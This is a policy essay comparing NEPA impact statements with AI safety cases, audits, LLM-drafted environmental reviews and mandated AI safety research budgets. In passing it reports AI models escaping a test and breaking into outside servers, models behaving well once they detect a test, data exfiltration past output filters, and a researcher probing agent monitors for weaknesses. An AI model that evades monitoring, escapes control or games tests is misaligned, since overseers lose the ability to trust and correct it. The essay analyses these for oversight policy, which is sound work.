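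Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't copy itself out of the company's computers. It might argue that every outgoing connection passes through a filter, that the model can't change the filter, and that skilled attackers spent a month trying to get data past it and failed. A reader can see what the claim depends on. If the attackers never tried hiding data in ordinary web searches, the reader can point to that gap. Such gaps would be much harder to find from a list of test scores.

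But a safety case can become paperwork as easily as an impact statement. On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

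In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish". The people working on it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were collecting support for a conclusion they already believed. When BAE Systems handed the work over, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified, and the customer didn't realise how much remained. The team had identified the danger of fuel near hot pipes in the part of the aircraft where the fire started, but wrongly rated it improbable.

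Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have caught the fault, and he wanted to keep the method. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the name wouldn't suggest the answer, and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who worked with the aircraft. NEPA reformers have given similar advice since the 1970s. The Nimrod case also shows that a required document can go wrong without lawsuits, since nobody involved seems to have been writing for a judge. They had a contract to finish and didn't doubt their conclusion.

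AI developers can't assume that a new model is safe based on a 30-year record, as they might with a type of aircraft. But they have commercial reasons to want the safety case to succeed, and those reasons are much stronger when a training run costs billions of dollars. If a month's delay costs $100 million and a regulator can impose one for any gap in the argument, then L in the earlier model is five times the cost of a NEPA remand. OpenAI's proposal could therefore bring back the pressure to cover everything, which the state laws mostly avoid. Whether it did would depend on how the regulator treated a short safety case in which the developer admitted one serious weakness.

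Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases suit AI at all. Aircraft engineers mostly deal with complicated machines made of parts they understand. A large AI model is closer to a single part that nobody understands, and unlike an aircraft part, it may behave well during a test because it has detected the test. Others reply that this shows how much research remains, and that a developer who can't write a convincing case shouldn't go ahead. Another objection is that if the law accepts any case that satisfies the regulator, the regulator is open to political pressure, especially if officials believe a foreign rival is about to get ahead. Specific rules are harder to bend, but they would soon be out of date.

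### What happens when an outsider reads the argument

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done some of the most detailed outside reviews of developers' safety documents so far. Anthropic argued in a trial report published in October 2025 that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotaging its developer or users in a way that could lead to catastrophe. METR reviewed the report before publication, and its reviewers could see the passages Anthropic removed from the public version and say whether the removals hid anything that mattered to the conclusion.

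METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not zero, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. This is useful because readers learn that the conclusion holds even if some supporting arguments are weak, and can see which arguments Anthropic needs to improve. Anthropic published the criticism with its own report, although it had not resolved every objection.

In 2026 METR reviewed the corresponding report for Claude Opus 4.6. It again broadly accepted the conclusion but asked for better evidence on some points, including whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get around the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed some of them. Those fixes are the clearest change to come out of the reviews, and they resulted from testing the safeguards directly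 rather than from reading a report.

The reviews haven't led Anthropic to withdraw a model, but they gave it no reason to, since METR agreed with the conclusions. They therefore don't show what Anthropic would do if a reviewer decided the risk was too high. Anthropic also chose its reviewer and decided what to show it, whereas the Dutch authorities can't pick the experts the Netherlands Commission sends them. Anthropic's policy now provides for outside review of some risk reports, but the company can change that policy.

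Illinois will put auditors in a stronger position in 2028. The developer must give them unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, along with any other material they reasonably need. The developer pays for the audit but can't tie the fee to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The state and the public get a redacted report.

But the auditors check whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. They must look closely at internal controls, such as whether senior staff have real responsibility for safety, and may recommend ways to improve compliance. The law doesn't require them to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible or the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

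## What changes when language models write the analysis?

Federal agencies have started testing language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on environmental reviews. The most developed project is PermitAI at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a Department of Energy research centre. PNNL's *PermitAI* describes tools that search old reviews, sort public comments, help experts draft new documents with citations, and suggest categorical exclusions that might fit a project. The laboratory says the tools support expert review and don't replace it.

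The tools draw on a collection of past NEPA documents. It held 28,212 documents in December 2024, according to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business (2024). *NEPATEC v2.0* expanded it to about 120,000 documents from 60,000 projects, and the newest version, PNNL's *National Environmental Policy Act Text Corpus (NEPATEC3.0)*, has 188,330 files from 81,347 projects. Anyone who shares their contact details can download it. The collection partly fixes the scattered, unreadable records that Zapatka and Landau complained about.

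Most early pilots use AI to search and sort. PNNL (2025) reported that more than 200 federal evaluators were testing the search tool by August 2025. The engineering firm Jacobs is building a tool that groups comments by theme and by whether the writer supports the project, according to the law firm Saul Ewing (2025). The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* notes that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyse comments on its rules. An Interior Department order expands the use of AI in decisions but keeps a "human in the loop", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*.

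Drafting is more controversial. A 2026 conference talk for NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, described formatting and summarising data as meaningful uses of AI but called drafting full NEPA sections "frivolous".

### How good are the drafts?

*DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues), a joint project of PNNL and OpenAI, tested three AI agents on 102 drafting tasks taken from published impact statements. For each task, an expert told the agent what the section had to contain and which documents to use. Three language models then scored the drafts from 1 to 5 against the expert's criteria and the section the agency had published.

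| Agent | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 12.4 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 7.7 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 13.7 |

A score of 3 means the draft is partly correct, and a 4 means it is mostly correct. All three agents wrote more clearly than accurately, so officials who read only the summaries would have no sign from the prose that a figure was wrong.

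Human experts also graded drafts for 25 of the tasks and gave Claude Code an average of 4.10. But they saw only the best of five drafts, which the researchers had picked using the models' scores. Those scores relied on comparison with the published section, which an agency writing a new statement wouldn't have. The agents ran on 2025 models, though, and newer ones would probably do better.

The test also left out some of the hardest work, because someone had already decided what each section should cover and found the sources. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria don't fully capture whether a draft would hold up in court.

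OpenAI (2026) reports that the project's 19 experts estimated that agents could save one to five hours per subsection, up to about 15% of drafting time. Nobody seems to have published a measurement from a real review. If five hours is 15%, a subsection takes about 33 hours to draft, even though an agent produces its version in around ten minutes. Presumably most of the remaining time goes into gathering material, checking the draft and correcting it.

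OpenAI nonetheless expects average approval times to fall "from months to weeks". The median low-carbon energy EIS takes 33 months. Even if drafting took half of that time, a 15% saving in drafting would shorten the process by only about two and a half months. OpenAI has a commercial interest in predicting much faster approvals, but the benchmark looks fair, since a competitor's agent beat OpenAI's.

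### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. There seems to be no confirmed case of this in an American environmental review, but a similar error has appeared in a related court case. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that a government lawyer's brief had attributed phrases and a legal rule to an earlier decision that contains neither. The brief was about what belongs in an agency's administrative record, the kind of file that judges also use to review impact statements. AI Productivity (2026), a small technology website, reports that the lawyer first blamed an unfinished draft, then admitted using AI.

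South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publication because the draft cited fake research, according to Rest of World.

An invented source could go unnoticed for a long time in an impact statement, since few people check the references in such a long document. PermitAI can check citations against current regulations, which should catch an outdated rule. It's harder to catch a citation to a real wildlife study that doesn't support the claim, because someone has to read the study. The person most motivated to check will often be an opponent, who can use one fake reference to cast doubt on the rest of the statement.

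### Would a judge accept the reasoning?

In *Using AI in NEPA Review*, Saren (2025) argues that an agency may fail hard-look review if it can't explain how an AI system reached its conclusion. If a model predicts that an offshore wind farm poses a "minimal" risk to migrating birds, Saren thinks a court would want to know which variables the model used, how it weighted them, and how they led to the prediction. Other weak points include outdated training data, staff who accept the output without checking it, and a model biased toward the cheapest alternative because past agencies favoured it.

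Two Supreme Court decisions make it uncertain how judges will treat an agency's use of AI. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves without deferring to agencies. In *Seven County*, it told them to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about its analysis. Saren points out that a judge could apply either one. Whether NEPA lets a model replace human analysis looks like a question of law, while the choice of model settings looks like a technical one. Saren wrote before the Act of December 2026, which should help agencies because an approval now usually stands even when the agency loses in court.

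For ordinary drafting, the legal risk is probably smaller than Saren suggests. Consultants have written impact statements for decades, and judges review the reasons in the record regardless of who wrote them. If a machine-drafted section on groundwater cites real measurements and draws a sensible conclusion, and an official has checked it, an opponent has little to challenge. A prediction given without reasons is more vulnerable, and so is an explanation that a language model wrote after the prediction was made, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any conclusion.

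On disclosure, Saren wants Congress to require agencies to keep records of each model run, including the version, the data and their dates, the assumptions, and the thresholds behind words like "minimal". These records would be partly defensive documentation, but another analyst could also use them to rerun the bird model with a different turbine speed. Saren also recommends scores showing how much each variable contributed to a prediction. A judge could see from these scores that the autumn migration raised the predicted risk more than the lighting did, but somebody would have to count dead birds to find out whether the prediction was right.

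### Opponents have the same tools

*Litigating the Future* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that private parties will gain a lot from AI in environmental review, while the public sector will become a "punching bag". It looks at drafting, handling comments and defending decisions in court, the three slowest parts of the process.

The case is strongest for comments. Most of the comments on the withdrawal of the NEPA regulations were form letters, and an agency can answer all copies of a form letter with one response. With a language model, a campaign group could give every supporter a different letter with its own technical objection, and the agency would have to work out which ones raised something new. Opponents who may want to sue have an extra reason to do this because of the new rule on detailed comments.

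AI can help agencies sort public comments, but Saren warns that grouping them may lose their details. Suppose a rancher writes that a particular well ran dry the last time someone pumped groundwater nearby. If software files this under "groundwater concerns" with 4,000 other comments, the agency may miss a fact it didn't already have.

Lawsuits are likely to increase less, because however easy AI makes it to write a brief, plaintiffs in a NEPA case must still show direct harm and file within 150 days. People do use AI in court, often badly. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson count more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, from lawyers and from people representing themselves, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Courts around the world had issued an estimated 712 decisions about such material, about 90% of them in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's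 *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. These figures cover only the failures, since nobody notices when AI helps write a good brief.

Developers also gain, and Acharya and colleagues expect more project sponsors to prepare their own NEPA documents for agencies to review. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) announces plans to extend its search tools to companies and the public. An agency could then have the same five biologists to check a 600-page draft from the developer and 600 pages of objections from its opponents, both written in a week. The Foundation's prediction seems right about this part of the work, but its concern about the courts carries less weight since the Act of December 2026.

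### When should a rule take effect?

Cheaper paperwork also affects the debate about regulating AI itself. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) predicts that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own, which it calls "automated compliance". A developer's AI could run the required tests on a new model, compile the transparency report, watch for incidents and notify the regulator.

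If a government regulates AI too early, it may burden small companies for little benefit, but if it waits, it may fail to prevent a disaster. O'Keefe and Frazier usually disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI, but they both think automation makes this tradeoff less severe. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a legislature passes a rule now but the rule takes effect only once AI has brought the cost of complying below a set level. For example, a state could pass a law requiring a risk report from every AI start-up that takes effect when software can prepare one for $10,000.

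The proposal works best for administrative costs, such as filling in forms. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish these from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product, and accept that regulation can stay expensive after the paperwork becomes cheap. If a company has to delay a model for three months, a free report saves it little compared with the cost of the delay. A danger could also arise before the compliance software is ready.

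The trigger also needs a test of whether the software does the job, and the impact-statement benchmark shows how hard such a test is to design. The benchmark can measure whether a draft has the right sections and mostly correct facts, but not whether writing it helped anyone notice a problem. If a government used a similar score as its trigger, a reporting duty might take effect just as companies became able to fulfil it without thinking about the risks.

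O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that using compliance software properly could count as evidence that a company has complied. This would spare honest companies a lot of trouble, but it would also give a defensive company a reason to run the recognised software and stop there, even if its engineers suspected a danger that it doesn't test for.

### More pages, or more readers?

In the earlier model, a defensive writer covers a useless topic if doing so lowers the risk of remand by enough to justify the cost. The Act raised that threshold to five percentage points for a $50,000 topic. If a language model could cover the same topic for $500, the threshold would fall to 0.05 points, a fifth of what it was before the Act. Cheap drafting could therefore more than cancel the Act's effect on length, with the extra text going into appendices, where page limits don't apply.

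The effect of language models depends on how carefully agencies check the drafts. With the experts' 15% saving, the topic would still cost $42,500 and the threshold would hardly move. Costs fall sharply only if nobody checks the text properly, so the agencies that add the most pages may also add the least reliable ones.

PNNL is also collecting the documents from NEPA lawsuits. In *PermitTEC v0.1*, Bhattacharjee, Mohankumar and colleagues (2026) say they hope the collection will help predict a project's legal risk and identify common grounds for lawsuits. Forest Service staff seem to have overestimated how much longer documents protected them, so better estimates could lead an agency to drop topics over which agencies almost never lose a case. But an agency worried about being sued could also use the data as a checklist of every issue plaintiffs have raised.

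Language models should help the people who now give up on these documents. Using a model with access to the corpus, they could learn in minutes that the Mountain Valley Pipeline crosses far more landslide-prone ground than most pipelines, or find the page about their own street. But opponents can search for gaps just as quickly, which makes any omission riskier for the agency and gives it another reason to write more.

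The effect on the writers may matter more. If Gerrard is right that impact statements mostly influence the people who prepare them, those people learn nothing when a model fills in the wetlands section after the engineers have settled the layout. They could learn more by using the model earlier, when a team could get rough analyses of ten layouts in an afternoon, before anyone was attached to one. Saul Ewing quotes a description of one pilot tool as "helpful for the siting and design phase", which is when plans are easiest to change.

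Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by measuring several things on similar projects.

| What to measure | If cheap drafting matters more | If cheap reading matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the body and appendices together | A large rise | Little change |
| Near-identical wording for sites with different risks | More of it | Less, because reviewers notice it |
| Public comments | Many more, but few that change a plan | More that identify a specific error and get it fixed |
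| Laypeople's understanding of the project | As poor as in the Illinois experiment | Clearly better when they can question the document |

Both effects could be strong at once, so statements could double in length while people understand them better. The test of understanding is therefore more informative than the word count.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because so much else has changed. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NEPA Everyone Is Arguing About Doesn’t Exist Anymore* points out, for instance, that the statute never required a draft EIS. If agencies stop publishing drafts, the public will have less to comment on, whether or not the agencies use AI. An agency could avoid most of these problems by giving AI drafting tools to a randomly chosen half of its field offices a year before the others. Both groups would work under the same law and face the same judges.

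## Would required AI safety research aim at defence or at discovery?

Existing AI laws require developers to describe the dangers of the models they build. A research duty would require them to devote a minimum share of their budget, staff or computing power to research on building safer models, whether or not they had a model ready to release.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known call for such a share. They urged major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. A wide range of work would count towards that third, including studies of how models reach their answers, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse.

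Other proposals set the share in computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have companies devote about 5% of their compute to safety research at first and about 25% later. IFP, a think tank, proposes incentives for companies to move resources into safety research or into spreading the use of existing AI, but only once automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk.

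No law yet seems to require AI companies to devote a set share of their resources to safety research. Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 overview from the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections among the American states' requirements, but no minimum for research. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require testing, safety plans and outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Its four commitments, described in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, all concern internal controls and who checks them.

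*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how much extra safety research might reduce the risk of catastrophe. Gan's imaginary company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research (work that makes AI models more powerful), 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In one scenario, this allocation leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety cuts that chance to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the dangerous period. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

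Gan assumes that safety compute produces knowledge. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, the extra research lowers H from about 1.39 to 0.71, and the chance of catastrophe from about 75% to 51%. If half of the research produced no knowledge and the reduction in H halved as a result, the chance would be about 65%, although customers would have given up just as much. The value of a research duty therefore depends heavily on what developers choose to study.

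### A share of what?

OpenAI's voluntary pledge shows how much the wording matters. In 2023 the company promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, for research on controlling superintelligent AI. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute makes this promise and then doubles its compute every year. After four years it has 1,600 units. The pledge covers 20 of them, just over 1%, while a promise of 20% of all its compute would cover 320.

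Even press accounts of the pledge differ. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes it as 20% of the company's total compute. It also reports that Jan Leike, who co-led the team meant to receive the compute, complained when he left in 2024 that the team was "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team. A few months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed the pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes it as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety measures", a much broader category. Without an audited record, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise.

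A budget share has the same problem. If a developer spends $3 billion on AI research and must spend a third of that on safety, its quota is $1 billion. If it classifies $1.2 billion of the research as ordinary product engineering, the quota falls to $600 million, with no reduction in capability research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting every technical cost that goes into a final system, because developers could use a narrower definition to leave costs out. A staff quota would be even easier to meet on paper, since a manager can change an engineer's job title.

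Auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them. It proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then be paying for research that its rivals could copy.

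Publication would discourage that kind of cheating, but it could also make the research less useful. A company might keep its newest code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. It would also have to publish any embarrassing findings, which would give it another reason to choose topics unlikely to produce them.

Instead of requiring safety research, regulators could limit capability research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capability research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, and most of the freed compute serves customers. A company under such a limit gains nothing by padding its safety research, because it could earn money with the same compute. But the limit doesn't require the company to do any safety research.

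### Why a developer might choose the duller study

Whoever has to show an auditor that a company has met its research quota has good reasons to prefer work that is easy to count, safe to publish and unlikely to embarrass anyone. Running a standard test on forty models produces forty reports with clear dates and costs. A researcher who spends a year trying to understand why a model lies may end up with no results, or with findings that the company's lawyers would prefer she hadn't written down.

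Many easily counted things are poor measures of safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks and found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlated closely with the models' general ability and the amount of computing used to train them. A company could therefore report a better safety score every year just by building more capable models. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, worries that evaluations give companies a target to optimise.

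The closest evidence from inside a developer comes from Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the company's safety policy, said the earlier commitments had created pressure to underplay models' abilities in internal risk assessments. An alarming result could have forced the company to stop, which gave it a reason to avoid one. Karnofsky was defending the change and may have stressed the old policy's faults, but this is still an awkward thing for a company to admit.

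To see when this pressure would change a company's choice, suppose a developer owes $100 million of safety research. It can either repeat a standard evaluation on more models or study whether its training method teaches models to behave well only when they detect a test. The method has a 20% chance of having this flaw, and the study will find the flaw if it exists.

The evaluation is worth $5 million to the developer as publicity. Finding the flaw would save a future product and be worth $150 million after the cost of the fix, so the study is worth $30 million on average. Each project costs $100 million, so the developer would do neither without a legal duty. If the law requires it to spend the money anyway and both projects count, it chooses the study.

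Suppose the auditor checks only whether the money went to safety research. The evaluation obviously qualifies, but the study involves training many models in different ways, which looks like product development. If there is a 30% chance that the auditor rejects the study and makes the developer spend another $100 million, the study's expected value falls to zero, so the developer chooses the evaluation. The developer would choose the study if it were approved in advance, or if anything else kept the chance of rejection below 25%.

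Under liability, the result depends on whether a court excuses ignorance. Suppose both projects count and the flaw, if it exists, will cause $500 million of harm. Models that customers already use would cause $200 million of this, and later models, which the developer could fix, would cause the rest. If the developer must pay only for flaws it knows about, running the study adds an average of $40 million in damages, so the study is worth −$10 million. The evaluation is still worth $5 million because it doesn't reveal the flaw to the developer.

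If the developer must pay whether or not it knew, the study is still worth −$10 million. But the evaluation is now worth −$95 million, because the developer has a 20% chance of having to pay for the full $500 million of harm. The developer therefore runs the study.

Experts could judge each project by what people are likely to learn from it. If a panel credits the repeated evaluation with only 60% of its cost, the developer owes another $40 million of research and the evaluation is worth −$35 million. The study gets full credit. The table leaves out the original $100 million, which the developer must spend in every case.

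| What the developer faces | Value of the evaluation | Value of the study | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects count | $5 million | $30 million | Study |
| Audit by spending, with a 30% risk that the study is rejected | $5 million | $0 | Evaluation |
| Liability only for known flaws | $5 million | −$10 million | Evaluation |
| Liability whether or not the flaw was known | −$95 million | −$10 million | Study |
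| Expert judgement | −$35 million | $30 million | Study |

Expert judgement would favour the study even if the developer also had to pay for known flaws, since −$10 million is better than −$35 million. But the panel can only judge the projects it sees, and a developer that fears what the study would find may instead propose something new, interesting and harmless.

### Where the comparison with NEPA breaks down

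Unlike a NEPA review, a research duty wouldn't have to be tied to one approval. A developer's research programme covers a year and many models. An opponent might find a neglected topic, but that wouldn't halt a release unless the law made releases depend on the research. The developer would therefore have much less reason to cover every conceivable topic.

Developers also want some of the results for themselves. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. No law required this, but the work included better protection against theft and fixes for more than 18,000 security issues, which benefit Anthropic directly.

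A developer benefits less from research on dangers that may arise years later, or on methods that any rival can copy. The AI Futures Project warns that even a well-run limit on near-term risk may not encourage enough long-run safety research. Requiring such research could do the most good, but the developer also has the least reason of its own to do that research well.

Private opponents may not be able to sue over a research quota, because the existing state laws mostly leave enforcement to officials. But a federal law could increase the pressure to keep records. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". A company that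 doesn't know either has a reason to keep evidence of everything, at least until the regulator explains what it wants.

These differences make developers less likely to write thousands of pages to cover every topic, but they do less to stop developers from avoiding awkward questions. A developer can have an incentive to avoid them even if nobody can challenge its research programme, because one bad finding might delay a model or help an injured customer in court.

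Whether NEPA is the right comparison is disputed. In his essay "AI Regulation is Unsafe", Maxwell Tabarrok warned against relying on government regulation to make AI safer. One respondent agreed that some regulations backfire but asked why AI rules should resemble NEPA and not the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. For his argument to work, Tabarrok would have to show that failures like NEPA were more relevant to AI, or more common, than the successes.

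The findings of *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) are a fair objection to using NEPA as a warning about AI regulation in general. The researchers searched for American agencies that might offer lessons for AI and scored them on measures such as expertise, risk assessment and large fines against powerful companies. The Environmental Protection Agency came first by a wide margin, and its highest-scoring regulation was the one on hazardous air pollutants, issued under the Clean Air Act. The scores measure how relevant an agency might be, not how well its rules worked, and the researchers don't endorse the rules.

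NEPA, however, is the closer comparison for a research duty. A regulator can limit the pollution from a chimney and measure it, but nobody can measure the danger of an AI model as reliably. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit on existential risk, perhaps 1% a month, but outside assessors would have to estimate the risk largely by judgement. A research duty avoids this problem because, like NEPA, it requires work instead of a measurable result. If the required research produced better measurements of danger, a law more like the Clean Air Act might become possible.

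### When a finding becomes evidence

Research that helps a company protect its customers may also be quoted against it in a lawsuit. Allegations against Meta suggest how this risk can affect research. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on children in virtual reality. The employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked sensitive studies. According to the documents, the company had suggested describing findings more vaguely and involving lawyers so that legal privilege would protect the research.

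Meta denied suppressing research and said the employees had selected a few examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. That figure is evidence against a general ban on such research, but it doesn't show whether lawyers steered researchers away from certain questions. A research quota that counted studies wouldn't show that either.

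Researchers may also worry about sharing what they find. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Three months earlier, some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the incident. OpenAI denied that safety concerns were the reason and said the researchers had violated rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

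Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which side is right. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, uncertainty about the rules could discourage a researcher from consulting an outsider.

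Some proposals would give good-faith research legal protection. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour under which AI companies would promise not to sue independent researchers or suspend their accounts for responsible testing. This would help outsiders find flaws, but it wouldn't protect a developer from the consequences of its own findings. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections for employees could win very large majorities in Congress.

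Under a policy dating from 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and fixes it. The agency can still recover money the company saved by breaking the law. An AI regulator could offer developers the same deal for flaws they find themselves, so that they would have less to fear from looking for them.

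Compensating people who have already been harmed is the difficult part. If the protection covered private lawsuits, the developer would again have a reason to run the uncertain study in the example, but customers might have to bear the $200 million loss from the older models. Making the developer pay whether or not it knew about the flaw also gives it a reason to run the study, and customers still get compensation. This works less well for a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

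Bengio and colleagues would also hold developers liable if their safety claims turned out to be false. Developers would then have a good reason to check a claim before publishing it, but just as good a reason to claim less, as some may already do in their safety frameworks.

### What the earlier designs would look like here

A regulator could have outside specialists review a developer's research plan before the developer spent the money. The specialists would publish their opinion on whether the plan addressed the most serious dangers, as the Dutch commission does for environmental reports. The developer could pay for the review but shouldn't choose the specialists. Anthropic's draft bill allows payment for outside evaluations as long as the payment doesn't compromise the evaluators' independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

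This design may need more qualified reviewers than are available. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating the leading models work for the companies that build them. Reviewers also need computing power, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers are already struggling with its rising cost. A small panel might also favour familiar methods because it lacked time to understand unusual ones.

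Follow-up would mean asking the developer, before a project began, what result would lead it to change its training or delay a release. A year later, a monitor would check what the project had found and whether the developer had acted on it. For the uncertain study, the developer might agree to stop using the training method if models behaved much worse once they no longer recognised the test. Follow-up would make a bad result harder to explain away, but it would suit exploratory research badly, because a useful idea may take five years to mature and nobody can list every surprising result in advance.

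Developers could also meet the duty by paying into a shared research fund. The UK's AI Security Institute runs one, the Alignment Project, which has supported its first 60 projects in eight countries. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says over £27 million is available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The researchers it funds have no product of their own to protect, and several companies can use the same result. The fund is much smaller than the single $100 million obligation in the example.

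Outside researchers may lack access to the newest models, so their work couldn't replace research inside the companies. Cooperation between companies also raises legal problems, because American law gives joint research only partial protection from antitrust claims, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Ordinary research on detecting deception should be easier to defend than an agreement to slow AI development, but companies would have to keep the two separate. A public fund that chose its own projects could avoid some of these legal problems.

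An enforceable rule could require a developer to fix or stop using a training method that research had shown to be dangerous. Without such a rule, a developer could report a serious danger and carry on, as agencies can under NEPA. But if only a bad finding triggered the rule, companies would have a reason not to look. The regulator could avoid this by requiring developers to answer the research question before a large training run, so that skipping the study would delay them just as finding a flaw would. This would again tie the research to a single approval and bring back some of NEPA's pressure to overprepare, so the requirement should apply to only a few important questions.

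Researchers could write candidly in a protected research plan. Each year the developer would list its most worrying unanswered questions and explain which it planned to study. Regulators and outside reviewers could read the full plan, while the public would see a summary and how much the developer spent. Opponents couldn't use the plan itself as evidence of fault, but the protection shouldn't cover facts about an accident or a failure to act on a known danger.

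AI has no public measure of results as good as the chemical-use figures that Massachusetts factories report, so secrecy would be harder to justify. The benefit might also fade over time, as it seems to have with the factory plans. A regulator could respond by requiring new questions every few years.

### When agents can fill the quota

AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, could make countable research very cheap. In the example, the $100 million might buy 40 evaluation reports at $2.5 million each. If agents reduced the cost to $25,000 a report, the same money would buy 4,000, and a developer that owed 40 could produce them for $1 million. Under a quota set in dollars or compute, the developer would still have to spend the full amount, but it could do so by having agents run small variations of the same test.

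Few reviewers could read 4,000 reports. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that don't advance capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 40% of the compute in this group went on padding, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of it. If only 5% did, there would be about a 21% chance of the sample including none. Readers would spot the most extensive padding this way, if they could recognise it from a description. An auditor could also rerun a few of the experiments.

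The uncertain study is worth $30 million to the developer, so if agents cut its cost too, from $100 million to $20 million, the developer would have a reason to run it even if the law didn't require it. But if courts made the developer pay only for flaws it knew about, the study would be worth −$10 million before counting the cost of running it, so the developer would avoid it even if agents ran it for free.
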